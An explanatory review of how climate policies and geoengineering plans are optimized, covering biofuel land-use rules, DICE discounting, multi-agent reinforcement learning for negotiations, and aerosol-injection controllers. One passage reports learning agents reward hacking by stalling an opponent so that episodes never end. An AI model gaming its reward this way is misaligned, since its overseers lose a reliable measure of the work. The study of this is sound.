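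Neither tax takes food prices into account. With the fossil-only tax and the strictest target, wheat costs more than ten times its 2005 price by the end of the century. Taxing forest carbon raises crop prices further, because farms must then compete with forests for land. Calvin, Wise and colleagues (2014) compared five designs for land and bioenergy policy and found a similar trade-off. Broad protection of land carbon cut emissions but made food more expensive. Taxes and limits on bioenergy barely affected food prices but could raise the price of carbon and energy.

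### Bioenergy in low-warming scenarios

The same problem appears in newer scenarios that keep warming well below 2 °C, many of which rely on bioenergy. In *Bioenergy-induced land-use-change emissions with sectorally fragmented policies*, Merfort and colleagues (2023) ran an integrated assessment model with and without bioenergy and attributed the difference in land emissions to the fuel. When energy and land faced the same carbon price, biofuel caused 12 grams of land-use emissions per megajoule. When land use was unregulated, it caused 92 grams over 30 years, more than burning fossil diesel emits.

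The researchers also tested a tax on biofuel based on its average land-use emissions. Total emissions fell because people used less biofuel, but each remaining litre caused about as much clearing as before, because the tax does not change what a farmer pays to clear a forest. Climatechange.ie's *State of global land regulation inadequate to control biofuel land-use-change emissions*, a briefing by the same researchers, reports that a price on all land carbon works better than fully protecting 90% of the world's forests, even if that price is well below the carbon price on energy. With partial protection, anyone who needs land can still clear the other 10%.

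That is a strong argument for regulating land directly, but one country can't regulate land in the rest of the world. Governments that control only their own fuel markets have to decide how to respond to land clearing elsewhere.

### Where governments draw the line in 2026

California's fuel standard assigns each fuel a carbon intensity that includes estimated emissions from indirect land-use change, and suppliers earn credits or incur deficits accordingly. The benefit of including these emissions may be small. *The social inefficiency of regulating indirect land use change due to biofuels* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2017) estimated that adding an indirect land-use factor to a national standard would lower cumulative emissions from 2007 to 2027 by only a further 1.3% to 2.6%.

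The score must also be a single number, although the models disagree. The United Nations' aviation agency uses two models for its airline offsetting scheme. It averages their estimates when they differ by less than 8.9 grams per megajoule, and otherwise uses the lower one plus a small penalty. Resources for the Future describes the opposite approach of choosing a number near the top of the plausible range, because underestimating the damage may do more harm than overestimating it. That would be safer for forests but could block some fuels that do cut emissions.

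The European Union considered the estimates too uncertain to include in a score and chose constraints instead. Fuels from food and feed crops can count for no more than 7% of a country's transport energy, or one percentage point above its 2020 share if that is lower. By 2030, countries must also phase out fuels with a high risk of indirect land-use change, which include palm oil fuels unless a producer can certify them as low-risk. The EU's separate mandate for aviation fuel excludes food and feed crops.

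The United States has narrowed its accounting boundary. The 45Z tax credit pays fuel producers more the further their life-cycle emissions fall below a baseline. Congress originally included indirect land-use change in that calculation, but in July 2025 it told the Treasury to leave it out, and it extended the credit through 2029. Suppose a credit pays $1 a gallon for a fuel with no emissions and nothing for a fuel at 50 grams per megajoule. A crop fuel with 35 grams from production and 12 from land-use change would earn 6 cents a gallon under the old rule and 30 cents under the new one, even though its emissions would be the same. The Renewable Fuel Standard still works by volume, although the schedule that Congress wrote ended in 2022 and the EPA now sets the amounts.

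The European limits also have a gap, because suppliers can switch to another vegetable oil as palm oil is phased out. The cap on all food and feed crops does more to prevent this, since rapeseed counts towards it just as palm does. But the cap applies only to fuel that counts towards European targets, and a country outside the EU can still pay its own suppliers to burn the same oils.

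## Economic climate models that maximize one number

Biofuel rules went wrong because they left emissions uncounted. One remedy is to convert every cost and benefit of climate policy into one unit and add them up. The best-known attempt is DICE, an integrated assessment model that the economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990 and that helped him win a Nobel prize in 2018. The United States and other governments have used it to calculate the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. But the total can rise while some of the people counted in it are badly hurt, and the policy that ranks best depends on how the costs and benefits are weighted.

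### What DICE adds up

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, set out the latest version, DICE-2023. The optimizer chooses how much the world saves and how fast it cuts emissions, in five-year steps, to maximize

*W* = Σ *L*(*t*) × *U*(*c*(*t*)) × *Π*(*t*), where *U*(*c*) = *c*^(1−*φ*) / (1−*φ*)

Here *L* is the world's population, *c* is consumption per person, and *Π* is a discount factor that shrinks as time *t* increases. *U* turns consumption into well-being, and *φ* sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

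Warming lowers *W* by reducing economic output and therefore consumption. Damage grows with the square of the temperature rise, reaching 3.1% of output at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. Of the 3.1%, 1.6 percentage points come from published damage studies and 1.0 from a study of tipping points. Barrage and Nordhaus added the other 0.5 based on their judgement of what the studies miss, and they note that most of the studies leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. The formula does not include the speed of warming. The death of a coral reef counts only as lost output, so slightly faster growth elsewhere can offset it.

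The world average also hides who loses. Suppose a farmer who lives on $2,000 a year loses $200 of it to warming. If *φ* is 1, which makes *U* the logarithm, the farmer loses 26 times as much well-being as a lawyer on $50,000 would from losing the same $200. DICE counts the two losses as equal because it applies *U* to average consumption, which falls by the same amount in both cases. Regional versions of the model can capture some of the difference.

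### The price of harm in 2125

Economists usually calculate the discount rate for future consumption with the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = *δ* + *φ* × *g*

The first term, *δ*, discounts people's well-being simply because they live later. The second discounts a dollar because its recipient will be richer, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, compare Nordhaus's values for *δ* and *φ* with the median answers from a survey of 173 experts. With growth of 2% a year, a harm of $1 million in 2125 is worth the following in 2025:

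| Weights | Discount rate | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (*δ* = 1.5%, *φ* = 1.45) | 4.4% | $13,500 |
| Median expert (*δ* = 0.5%, *φ* = 1) | 2.5% | $85,000 |
| All generations equal (*δ* = 0, *φ* = 1) | 2.0% | $138,000 |

An optimizer using Nordhaus's weights would not spend $14,000 in 2025 to prevent the harm, while one using the median expert's weights would spend six times that amount.

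People disagree about *δ* for ethical reasons. Many think every generation should count equally, while others infer some impatience from returns on capital markets. The growth term rests on a forecast that people in 2125 will be about seven times richer. If the harm falls on people whose incomes haven't grown, it is valued at $607,000 instead of $85,000 under the median expert's weights. This makes using a world average a more serious problem, because a single growth rate discounts harm to the farmer's descendants as if their incomes had grown as much as everyone else's.

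DICE-2023 adjusts its discount rate for risk and for uncertainty about growth. The rate starts at about 4.5% a year and declines over time, so the model discounts distant harms less than it would at a constant 4.5%.

### The optimal temperature keeps falling

The optimal policy in the 2016 version of DICE let the world warm by 3.5 °C by 2100. Hänsel and colleagues kept the model's structure and updated its inputs in stages.

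| Inputs, each row adding to the one above | Optimal warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | 3.5 °C |
| Newer carbon cycle and temperature response | Just under 3 °C |
| Damage of 6.7% of output at 3 °C, up from 2.1% | 2.2 °C |
| Experts' discounting | 2.0 °C or 1.7 °C |
| Deeper cuts in other greenhouse gases | 1.8 °C or 1.5 °C |

The last two rows give two figures because there are two ways to combine the experts' views. The higher figure comes from running the model once for each expert and taking the median result, and the lower figure comes from running it once with the median *δ* and the median *φ*.

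Most of the fall in the optimal temperature came before the ethical weights were changed. The old carbon cycle had overstated how much carbon dioxide stays in the air when total emissions are low, which made low temperatures look harder to reach than they are. However, each change's share of the fall depends on the order of the steps. Changing only the discounting in the original model lowers the optimum by 0.5 °C or 1.1 °C.

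Barrage and Nordhaus also report a significantly lower optimal temperature in DICE-2023 than Nordhaus had estimated before. A summary by the investment firm Mirova puts it at 2.6 °C by 2100, with a social cost of carbon of about $66 a ton. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* used three economic models with damage of 10% to 12% of output at 3 °C, and found an even lower optimum, below 2 °C. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* estimates $185 a tonne, compared with the US government's $51 at the time, but with a wide range of $44 to $413.

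A better solver would not have corrected any of this. Given the 2016 inputs, it would have found 3.5 °C more quickly.

Defenders of cost-benefit models can reasonably reply that explicit weights are open to debate. Hänsel and colleagues could test 173 sets of ethical views because *δ* and *φ* are written down in the model. With all their updates, about three-quarters of those views made the 2 °C target optimal, and about a third made 1.5 °C optimal. A negotiated target also implies weights on the present and the future, but the treaty doesn't state them. The Nobel committee said that it was honouring Nordhaus's method and not his particular recommendations. Anyone who distrusts the damage estimates can also make temperature a constraint, as *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* does, and use the model to find the cheapest way to meet it.

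This reply is strongest on discounting, since a critic can change the discount rate and rerun the model. It is weaker on harms the damage function omits, because the model has no value for them that a critic could adjust.

### Exchange rates between gases

Adding up emissions also requires weights. Methane stays in the air for around a decade and carbon dioxide for centuries, so their relative importance depends on the period over which someone compares them. The 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change equates a tonne of fossil methane with about 83 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but with only about 30 over 100 years. (The 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 came from a 100-year exchange rate of this kind.)

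Suppose a government has $1,500 and can either stop a tonne of methane from leaking or prevent 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Under the 100-year weight, the methane counts as 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so preventing the carbon dioxide scores higher. Under the 20-year weight, it counts as 83 tonnes, so stopping the leak scores higher. Both weights are based on the same physics. Stopping the leak does more for people alive in the next few decades, and preventing the carbon dioxide does more for people in 2150. Choosing a period is therefore much like choosing a discount rate, though it looks more technical.

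DICE-2023 avoids the choice by assuming that the world cuts carbon dioxide and the other controllable gases by the same percentage. This prevents its optimizer from exploiting a bad exchange rate between gases, but also from favouring cheap methane cuts.

A short time horizon can mislead an optimizer even when the climate model is right. For example, burning coal releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet for centuries, and sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that cool it but wash out of the air quickly. Closing coal plants stops both emissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing a country's plants ends 0.05 °C of sulphur cooling almost at once, while the avoided carbon dioxide lowers the temperature by a further 0.005 °C every year. After five years, the world is 0.025 °C warmer than if the plants had stayed open. After ten years the two effects cancel, and after thirty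 the world is 0.1 °C cooler.

An optimizer that minimizes the temperature in year five would keep the plants open. One that minimizes the average temperature over the whole period would do the same if the period were shorter than 20 years. Either objective would also favour coal with more sulphur, since neither includes the damage to people's lungs.

*Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which used a fast emulator to train several programs together, shows both effects. In its simulation, decarbonizing energy cuts carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide at the same rate, while halting deforestation brings no comparable short-term warming. Each run ends in 2050, so the team added 15 more years of climate damage to the final reward to make later damage count in training. The team calls this a pragmatic fix and did not test how the learned policies change with the time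 horizon.

### Twenty-two policies instead of one

Another response to aggregation is to put off choosing the weights. Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built a model called JUSTICE in which 12 learning agents each control a region of the world. Every simulated year from 2015 to 2300, each agent chooses how much of its region's emissions to cut and how much of the region's income to invest. The agents all receive the same two rewards, one for a low global temperature and one for high global output after subtracting climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions.

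The team trained agents with 100 different weightings of the two rewards and kept the 22 policies that no other policy beat on both, a set called a Pareto front. Compared with the most extreme policy, one of the best for the climate gave up only a little cooling for a large economic gain. A government shown only one "optimal" policy could easily miss that option.

Biswas and colleagues compared the front with the result from RICE50+, a 57-region model related to DICE that maximizes a single measure of welfare. The RICE50+ result fell near the middle of the front, and one compromise policy from JUSTICE did slightly better on both average temperature and output. The range of choices on the front is a more useful result than this small advantage, which is weak evidence that the new method is better because the two models also simulate the climate differently. RICE50+ projects much lower long-run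 temperatures, which the team attributes to its simpler climate model.

The temperature reward is also flawed, because it gives more credit for the degree of cooling that prevents less damage. It equals 1/*T*, where *T* is warming in degrees since pre-industrial times. Reducing warming from 3 °C to 2 °C raises the reward by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, while reducing it from 2 °C to 1 °C raises it by 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, three times as much. In DICE-2023, however, the first reduction saves about 1.7% of output and the second only about 1.0%.

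This can change which future scores better. A world that stays at 2 °C gets an average temperature reward of 0.50, while one that spends half its time at 1.2 °C and half at 4 °C gets 0.54. The second world scores higher even though it is 0.6 °C hotter on average and, if damage grows as the square of warming, has more than twice as much damage. The output reward counteracts this because it subtracts damage, but a policymaker who increases the weight on temperature to be cautious is favoring the part of the reward that is least sensitive to extreme heat. A reward of −*T*² would avoid this problem.

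Keeping a Pareto front also doesn't remove every hidden choice about weights. A front built by training on weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on the two objectives. None is worse than another on both, but one of the first two has the highest weighted sum whatever the weights, so training would never find the third.

Fairness also has to be measured, and Biswas and colleagues used the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1. They found that emissions were more evenly spread under the compromise than under RICE50+, where the index rose to about 0.5 by 2100. But their version counts each region once, whatever its population, so it would record perfect equality if a region of a billion people and a region of a hundred million emitted the same amount. They say that designing fair policies would require separate equity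 objectives and smaller regions. They make no policy recommendations and acknowledge that the drastic early cuts in their results are infeasible.

### Regions with their own rewards

All the agents in JUSTICE share one reward, so none of them gains by free-riding (leaving the work to others), but governments often do. For example, a measure might cost one of four identical regions 2 units and prevent 1 unit of damage in each of the four. The world would gain 4 units for a cost of 2, but the region that acted would pay 2 and gain only 1, so no region would act if each maximized its own score. These scores are narrow objectives in a different sense, because each leaves out the other three regions.

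Small simulations show how much a shared goal matters. *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) tested learning agents in a very simple world with three quantities: carbon in the air, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. When all the agents shared the goal of staying far from environmental and economic danger, they reached a clean, growing economy in about 90% of runs. The success rate dropped sharply when one agent was rewarded for output alone. In an extreme case, an agent rewarded for carbon in the air defeated the others' efforts. Success also became rarer when the agents kept the same goal but one suffered less climate damage, although that agent's own score rose.

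The same study includes a clear case of reward hacking. Agents earned reward each year for being far from danger, and a run ended when the world reached the good outcome. Without discounting, some agents facing a hostile opponent could collect more reward by slowing the opponent down and never reaching that outcome. The team introduced discounting to prevent this. Discounting can shrink a $1 million harm in 2125 to $13,500, but it was useful here because it reduced the reward agents could gain by delaying.

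Agreements are the usual answer to free-riding. In *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) built RICE-N, a simulation in which learning agents run regional economies and negotiate over emissions. They tested both two-region deals and a "Basic Club". In the club, according to *AI4GCC* (2023), regions meet every five years to propose levels of emission cuts, and each commits to the highest level it accepts. Members then put tariffs on goods from regions that cut less. Both arrangements substantially reduced warming for a small loss of production and spread the cost of the cuts more evenly than when regions did not negotiate.

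That result is encouraging, but part of the solution is built into RICE-N. Once a region agrees to cut emissions, the model doesn't allow it to skip the cut. Real treaties have no such mechanism, and countries are often tempted to break their promises.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) models four identical regions as agents that propose commitments each year from 2016 to 2085, accept or reject them, and are then free to break them. Each region's reward is the negative of its own climate damage and policy costs, so a total closer to zero is better. As a benchmark, the team calculated that the collective reward is −87.12 if all four regions make a fixed, equal effort. If one region then cuts its effort, its own reward improves from −21.78 to −21.69, but the reward of each other region falls to −21.87. Every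 region therefore has a small incentive to cheat.

Promises without penalties did little to overcome it. The team then fined regions that fell short of what they had accepted. They set climate damage to medium and did three training runs at each level of fine.

| Penalty | Collective reward | Broken commitments | Highest average pledge by any region (0 to 1) | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
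| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | Not applicable | Not reported | 1.54–1.56 °C |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 5 to 15 of 69 | 0.68 | 1.47–1.48 °C |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | None | 0.83 | 1.47 °C |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | None | 0.32 | 1.47–1.48 °C |

A low penalty was enough to beat the equal-effort benchmark, even though regions still broke some commitments. A high penalty produced perfect compliance, partly because regions stopped making ambitious pledges. The high penalty therefore looks as good as the medium one by compliance rate, although its collective reward was worse in at least one run. But peak warming was nearly the same under all three penalties, so the less ambitious pledges did not raise it.

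The study used only three runs and four identical regions, so the pattern is more credible than the numbers. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and point out that real negotiations depend on differences in income, damage and bargaining power, which they deliberately removed. The Paris Agreement also relies on countries publishing their pledges and reviewing one another's progress, and has no fines to tune.

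## How algorithms choose where to inject aerosols

Anyone planning stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) has to decide how much sulphur dioxide to spray, at which latitudes and heights, and in which seasons. Longitude matters little, because stratospheric winds soon spread the particles around the globe, but latitude matters a lot. Particles injected over the equator build up in a narrow band there, while those injected at 30° drift towards the nearer pole. At 60°, particles fall out sooner and there is little sunlight to reflect in winter, so Brody and colleagues consider only spring injections there.

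An optimizer can also time the cooling badly if its objective includes the temperature at only one date. Soldatenko and Yusupov (2017), in *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering*, used a very simple climate model with one temperature for the whole planet, in which the optimizer controlled only the reflectivity of the aerosol layer. It had to return the temperature in 2100 to its 2020 level with the least effort, measured as the sum of squared reflectivity over the years. Early cooling does little to meet this target because most of it wears off before 2100. The optimal plan therefore does almost nothing for decades and then doubles the reflectivity about every four years. With high emissions, the world warms by 2.8 °C by about 2085, then cools by the same amount in 15 years to hit the target exactly. A constraint that warming may never exceed 1 °C removes the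 peak.

### Three temperatures and four latitudes

Most simulations of SAI avoid this problem by checking the climate every year. They use a feedback controller, an algorithm that keeps adjusting an action according to how far the measured result is from its target. The standard one comes from Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*. It has three targets, each a weighted average of temperature over the Earth's surface:

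| Target | Weight at latitude *ψ* | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₀ | 1 | Global mean temperature |
| *T*₁ | sin *ψ* | How much warmer the north is than the south |
| *T*₂ | (3 sin² *ψ* − 1)/2 | How warm the poles are compared with the equator |

Greenhouse gases raise the global mean temperature, *T*₀, and warm the Northern Hemisphere more than the Southern and the poles more than the tropics. Injecting aerosols at the equator offsets the rise in *T*₀ well but leaves some polar warming. The controller therefore uses four injection sites, at latitudes 15° and 30° in each hemisphere, and adjusts the amount injected at each site once a year.

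It starts from a forecast. The simulated world warms by about 0.06 °C a year without SAI, and one unit of aerosol optical depth (a measure of how much light the layer blocks) cools it by about 5.3 °C, so the optical depth should grow by about 0.011 a year. The controller then adds a correction. For the global mean, it is

correction = 0.028 × (latest year's error) + 0.028 × (sum of all yearly errors so far)

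Suppose the world is 0.2 °C too warm in the first year and 0.1 °C too warm in the second. The correction is 0.028 × 0.1 + 0.028 × 0.3 = 0.0112, about as much as an extra year of planned growth. The 0.3 is the sum of the two years' errors, and including it helps correct small, persistent errors. If the world stays 0.05 °C too warm year after year, the sum keeps growing, and so does the injection, until the error goes away. Similar rules shift the aerosol between hemispheres and between low and high latitudes.

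Kravitz and colleagues ran the controller in a detailed climate model from 2020 to 2099, with emissions high enough to warm the world by almost 5 °C. The three temperatures typically stayed within 0.19, 0.06 and 0.04 °C of their targets. Keeping them there in 2099 took 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and the aerosol layer that year was, on average, about two and a half times as thick as the one a similar model produced at the peak of the Pinatubo eruption.

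The controller did this even though its forecast was wrong. The team had based the forecast on ten-year test runs, which are too short for the Southern Ocean to cool much, and this resulted in far more injection in the south than was needed. As the ocean slowly responded, the controller cut the southern injections back, even though it contains no description of the ocean. The main attraction of feedback is that it can correct mistaken forecasts, which any real deployment would also begin with.

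But this controller measures only annual averages, so it can't correct seasonal errors. Near the poles, aerosols can cool only while the sun is up, whereas greenhouse warming is strongest in winter. To get the annual average right, the controller has to make summers too cold to compensate for winters that are too warm. In the simulation, Arctic sea ice in September grew beyond its 2020 extent. *T*₁ was also an unreliable proxy for the position of the tropical rain belt, the band of heavy rain near the equator, and Kravitz and colleagues suggest targeting that position directly if the goal is to hold the belt in place. They ran only one simulation, and its remaining regional changes were not statistically significant. The summer overcooling is probably real, though, because it has a clear physical cause.

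Researchers still use this controller. *Impacts of Sulfate Injection Geoengineering on Particulate Matter* (2026) uses simulations run with it to estimate effects on air pollution. A newer scenario for comparing climate models has a narrower objective. It injects equal amounts at 30°N and 30°S and controls only the global mean temperature. *Natural analogs for geoengineering suggest modest radiative plant gains* (2026) uses this scenario to study plant growth.

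### What is left after cancelling a degree

Brody and colleagues asked whether a solver with more latitudes to choose from could improve on the three-target controller. For any quantity, their method first adds the change per degree of greenhouse warming to the change per degree of aerosol cooling. The sum is the change that remains once SAI has cancelled the warming.

For example, offsetting a degree of greenhouse warming by injecting at 60°N and 60°S returns both mean temperature and mean rainfall to normal. The warming adds 0.065 millimetres of rain a day to the global average, and the cooling removes the same amount. However, the changes in *T*₂ add up to 0.072 − 0.223 = −0.151 °C. If that error followed exactly the smooth curve that *T*₂ measures, the poles would be about 0.75 °C too cold and the equator nearly 0.4 °C too warm.

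The same addition works for all seven strategies the team gave its solver. The table shows what remains for each degree of warming cancelled and the sulphur dioxide needed.

| Strategy | Mean rain (mm a day) | *T*₂ (°C) | Rain belt (degrees north) | September Arctic ice (million km²) | Sulphur dioxide (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equator | −0.022 | +0.014 | −1.2 | +0.5 | 17.4 |
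| 15°N and 15°S | −0.014 | −0.010 | −1.2 | +0.3 | 12.6 |
| 30°N and 30°S | −0.007 | −0.050 | −1.4 | +0.4 | 10.9 |
| 60°N and 60°S | 0.000 | −0.151 | −1.1 | +1.5 | 16.4 |
| 60°N only | +0.008 | −0.202 | −3.7 | +5.0 | 16.8 |
| 30°N only | +0.001 | −0.088 | −4.7 | +2.3 | 12.3 |
| Three-target controller | −0.014 | −0.012 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 11.8 |

All seven options in the table return the global mean temperature to its target, so a planner with no other objective could pick any of them. A planner who also wants normal mean rainfall would pick injection at 60°N and 60°S. But injecting only at 30°N scores almost as well on those two measures, even though it pushes the rain belt 4.7° south, more than 500 kilometres.

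Injecting aerosols only at 60°N leaves the most Arctic ice, 5 million square kilometres more than in the reference climate (the average for 2008 to 2027). But it also cools the north much more than the south, which moves the rain belt 3.7° south, because the belt tends to follow the warmer hemisphere. These side effects come partly from trying to maximize the ice. A planner who wanted to restore it to the reference level would choose the three-target controller, which comes within 0.1 million square kilometres of that level.

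Minimizing the tonnage of aerosol leads to injection at 30°N and 30°S, and in this case the narrow objective does fairly little harm. Rainfall and ice end up close to normal, though the rain belt is 0.9° further south than under the three-target controller. The latitudes that require the least aerosol happen to be reasonable ones, but minimizing tonnage doesn't guarantee this.

These picks come from comparing rows of the table. Brody and colleagues ran a more flexible search, in which the solver can blend the strategies:

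minimize *J* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (Σₖ *x*ₖ *β*ₖᵢ)², subject to Σₖ *x*ₖ = 1 and no negative injection at any latitude

Here *x*ₖ is the share of the cooling that comes from strategy *k*, *β*ₖᵢ is the leftover change in quantity *i* under that strategy (the numbers in the table), and *w*ᵢ is the weight on that quantity. Squaring the errors penalizes too much rain as heavily as too little, and one large error more heavily than several small ones.

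The best blend of two strategies can depend heavily on the weights and units in the objective. Suppose a share *x* of the cooling comes from 60°N and 60°S and the rest from the equator, and the objective counts only errors in mean rainfall and *T*₂. With both weights set to 1, the best *x* is about 10%. This blend nearly restores *T*₂ but leaves most of the rainfall deficit, because an error of 1 millimetre a day counts the same as an error of 1 °C, and rainfall errors in millimetres a day are small numbers. Raising the weight on rainfall to 100 raises the best *x* to 67%. If both weights are 1 but rainfall is measured in millimetres a year, every rainfall error becomes 365 times larger and the best *x* is almost 100%. The change of units alone moves nearly all of the cooling from the equator to high latitudes.

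Brody and colleagues repeated their main regional analyses after dividing each local error by the usual year-to-year variation at that place, which removes the units. The results were very similar.

With all seven strategies available, the solver can almost meet five targets at once: the three temperature targets, the position of the rain belt, and Arctic ice. The remaining errors are smaller than natural variability. In this model, even seven strategies are not enough to add global mean rainfall as a sixth target. A strategy can restore rainfall together with mean temperature, but not with any of the other four targets as well.

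All of this assumes that responses are additive. To test this, the team used the method to predict the effects of the three-target strategy and compared the prediction with a full simulation. The largest error was 49%, for the rain belt, but the strategy barely moves the belt, so the error is only about 0.13° and natural variability could explain it. The 23% error for *T*₁ is more worrying because natural variability can't explain it. The large contrasts in the table, such as a 3.7° shift against a 0.5° one, are therefore fairly reliable within this climate model, but the small ones are not.

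### Improvements too small to see

Global averages can hide regional damage, so Brody and colleagues also scored temperature and rainfall separately in each of the model's 55,296 grid cells. They then varied the relative weight of the two to trace a Pareto front. By construction, the points on the front score at least as well as every existing strategy, but it is harder to establish whether anyone could detect the difference.

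One reason to doubt the apparent gain is prediction error. The simulated three-target strategy lies slightly behind the temperature-optimal end of the front, but the linear method's prediction for that same strategy landed about halfway across the gap. Much of the gain could therefore come from the method rather than from a better plan. This is close to the optimizer's curse, since a solver searching through predictions will favour strategies whose performance the predictions overstate.

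The other reason is weather. The team had three runs of most strategies, identical except for natural variability, and the scores of those runs differ by about as much as the scores of some strategies do. In each individual run, some strategy on the front beats the existing ones, but nobody can know beforehand which one, because that depends on the weather. Modellers can average over more runs to find the true optimum for their model, but there is only one run in the real world, and an observer might never see the benefit.

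The most promising strategy is near the middle of the front. It seems to hold temperatures as well as the three-target controller and do detectably better on rainfall, provided that SAI is cooling the world by about 1 °C or more. A real programme would probably take decades to reach that much cooling. Brody and colleagues note that this could be too pessimistic, because climate models may understate how strongly regional climates respond compared with natural variability.

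When plans perform this similarly, other considerations can reasonably decide between them. For example, the solver's top strategies inject a lot of aerosol at the equator. When the team removed the equator from the options, the solver moved most of that injection to 15°N and 15°S, which used about 3 million tonnes less sulphur dioxide a year with no detectable loss in performance.

Larger differences between strategies eventually become visible. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier to recognize which of five strategies was running in a simulated world. All five started in 2035 and aimed for the same global mean temperature. They trained the classifier on two runs of each strategy and tested it on the third. Random guessing among the five strategies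 would be right 20% of the time.

| What the classifier could see | Best accuracy in any year | Strategies recognizable from |
|---|---|---|
| Global and regional temperature, rain and sea ice | 87% | 2043 |
| Global averages of all three | 73% | 2049 |
| Global mean temperature only | 40% | Never |

Each year's accuracy rests on only 15 guesses, so these percentages are rough. Global mean temperature could not be expected to distinguish the strategies, because each controller was holding it at the same value. A monitoring body that watched only this official target therefore could not tell equatorial injection from injection at 60°, although the two affect the tropics and the Arctic very differently. Even with all the available data, identifying the strategy took eight years, and these five strategies differ far more than neighbouring points on a Pareto front.

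### Learning by trial and error

Before a controller can be used, engineers must work out how each adjustment to the injections affects each climate target, and no one has used a standard controller to manage more than three targets at once. Reinforcement learning (RL) could avoid this advance work, because the program learns on its own which injections raise its reward.

In the first proposal, Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold wanted an agent that would choose one of ten injection levels for each of 73 latitude bands every year, which gives 10⁷³ combinations. Their climate model needs about 15 hours on one processor to simulate a year, so they planned to train the agent on an emulator and then check its plans in the original model. They reported no trained agent, and neither did a follow-up conference abstract, Agrawal and Schroder de Witt (2023), *Utilizing AI emulators to Model Stratospheric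 Aerosol Injections*.

The plan to train the agent on ten-year episodes looks risky in hindsight, because test runs of the same length misled Kravitz and colleagues about the Southern Ocean. The agent would have had no chance to learn what the ocean does after the tenth year.

The proposed reward counts only the worst-hit region. Rewards can differ a lot in how they treat a few large errors. Suppose plan A leaves ten equal regions 0.4 °C from their targets, while plan B leaves nine of them 0.1 °C away and the tenth 2 °C away. Plan B scores better on average error (0.29 against 0.4), but plan A scores better on average squared error (0.16 against 0.41), which Brody's solver uses, and under the worst-region rule. However, the worst-region rule would also rank a plan that left all ten regions 1.9 °C away above plan B, which is hard to defend.

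Quan and colleagues took the average-error route. In their simulations the carbon dioxide suddenly doubles, and each month the network, which sets the aerosol in seven latitude bands, receives the reward

*r* = −√[(temperature error / error without SAI)² + (water error / error without SAI)²]

where "water" means rainfall minus evaporation. Dividing by the error without SAI solves the problem of units. If both errors were as large as they would be without any aerosol, the reward would be −1.41, and a perfect month would score 0. The total, *R*, adds up 360 months.

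However, the reward averages the climate around each circle of latitude before measuring the error, so a drier India and a wetter Caribbean could cancel out. A good score therefore doesn't rule out such a pattern, which the network could do little to correct anyway because it can't vary the aerosol with longitude.

In the first task, aerosol injection starts at the same time as the doubling and has to keep the climate as it was. The untrained network scored about −400. After 34 training episodes of 30 simulated years each, it reached −99, and more training didn't help. That score is equivalent to both errors staying at about 19% of their size without SAI. The best constant, uniform layer of aerosol scored −124, equivalent to about 24%.

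That is an improvement over a weak baseline. Quan and colleagues chose the constant layer from a limited set of options as a simple reference, and they did not compare the network with the feedback controllers that researchers use. The study shows that RL can find a stable, sensible strategy in a climate model, but gives no evidence that it beats the standard method. A 2010 optimization study by Ban-Weiss and Caldeira offers a more informative comparison because it used the same model and the same treatment of aerosols. It handled temperature and water separately and found no pattern that clearly beat a uniform layer on water, whereas the network's pattern beat the uniform layer on temperature and water together.

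### A surge, a smoothed climate and half a planet

In the second task, injection begins about five years after the doubling, when the world has already warmed by 1.5 °C, and the network has to reverse the change. It learned to start with almost 50% more aerosol than it would need in the long run and to reduce the amount to that level within ten years.

The reason for the surge is the heat stored in the ocean. If the steady dose exactly cancels the effect of the extra carbon dioxide, the existing 1.5 °C of warming fades gradually as the ocean gives up its heat. In a simple one-layer model, a dose 50% larger brings the temperature back to the target in the time the steady dose takes to close just over half the gap. Every month away from the target lowers the reward, so the surge increases the total reward.

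The reward does not penalise the surge, because it has no term for the amount of aerosol, the speed of the change, or the value of going slowly enough to notice a mistake. Quan and colleagues see this as a warning about human planners too. Planners who begin early, to prevent warming, can build up gradually, while those who begin late, to reverse an emergency, have a reason to spray heavily at the start, when people know least about the side effects.

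The reward uses five-year averages to reduce a different flaw, the incentive to flatten the climate's natural swings. If a region is 0.1 °C too warm one year and 0.1 °C too cold the next, a yearly score that ignores the sign records an error of 0.1 °C both times. Averaging over five years before scoring cancels most of these swings.

This worked well, but not perfectly. As a check, the team scored an untouched simulation of the present-day climate against its own average. In the first task, the trained network scored slightly higher than that simulation, which means it was still damping natural variability a little. It may have been damping swings that last longer than five years, since those would survive the averaging. The effect is small and might do no harm, but the check is worth copying because a score higher than the target climate's own is a clear sign that the objective rewards something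 besides matching that climate.

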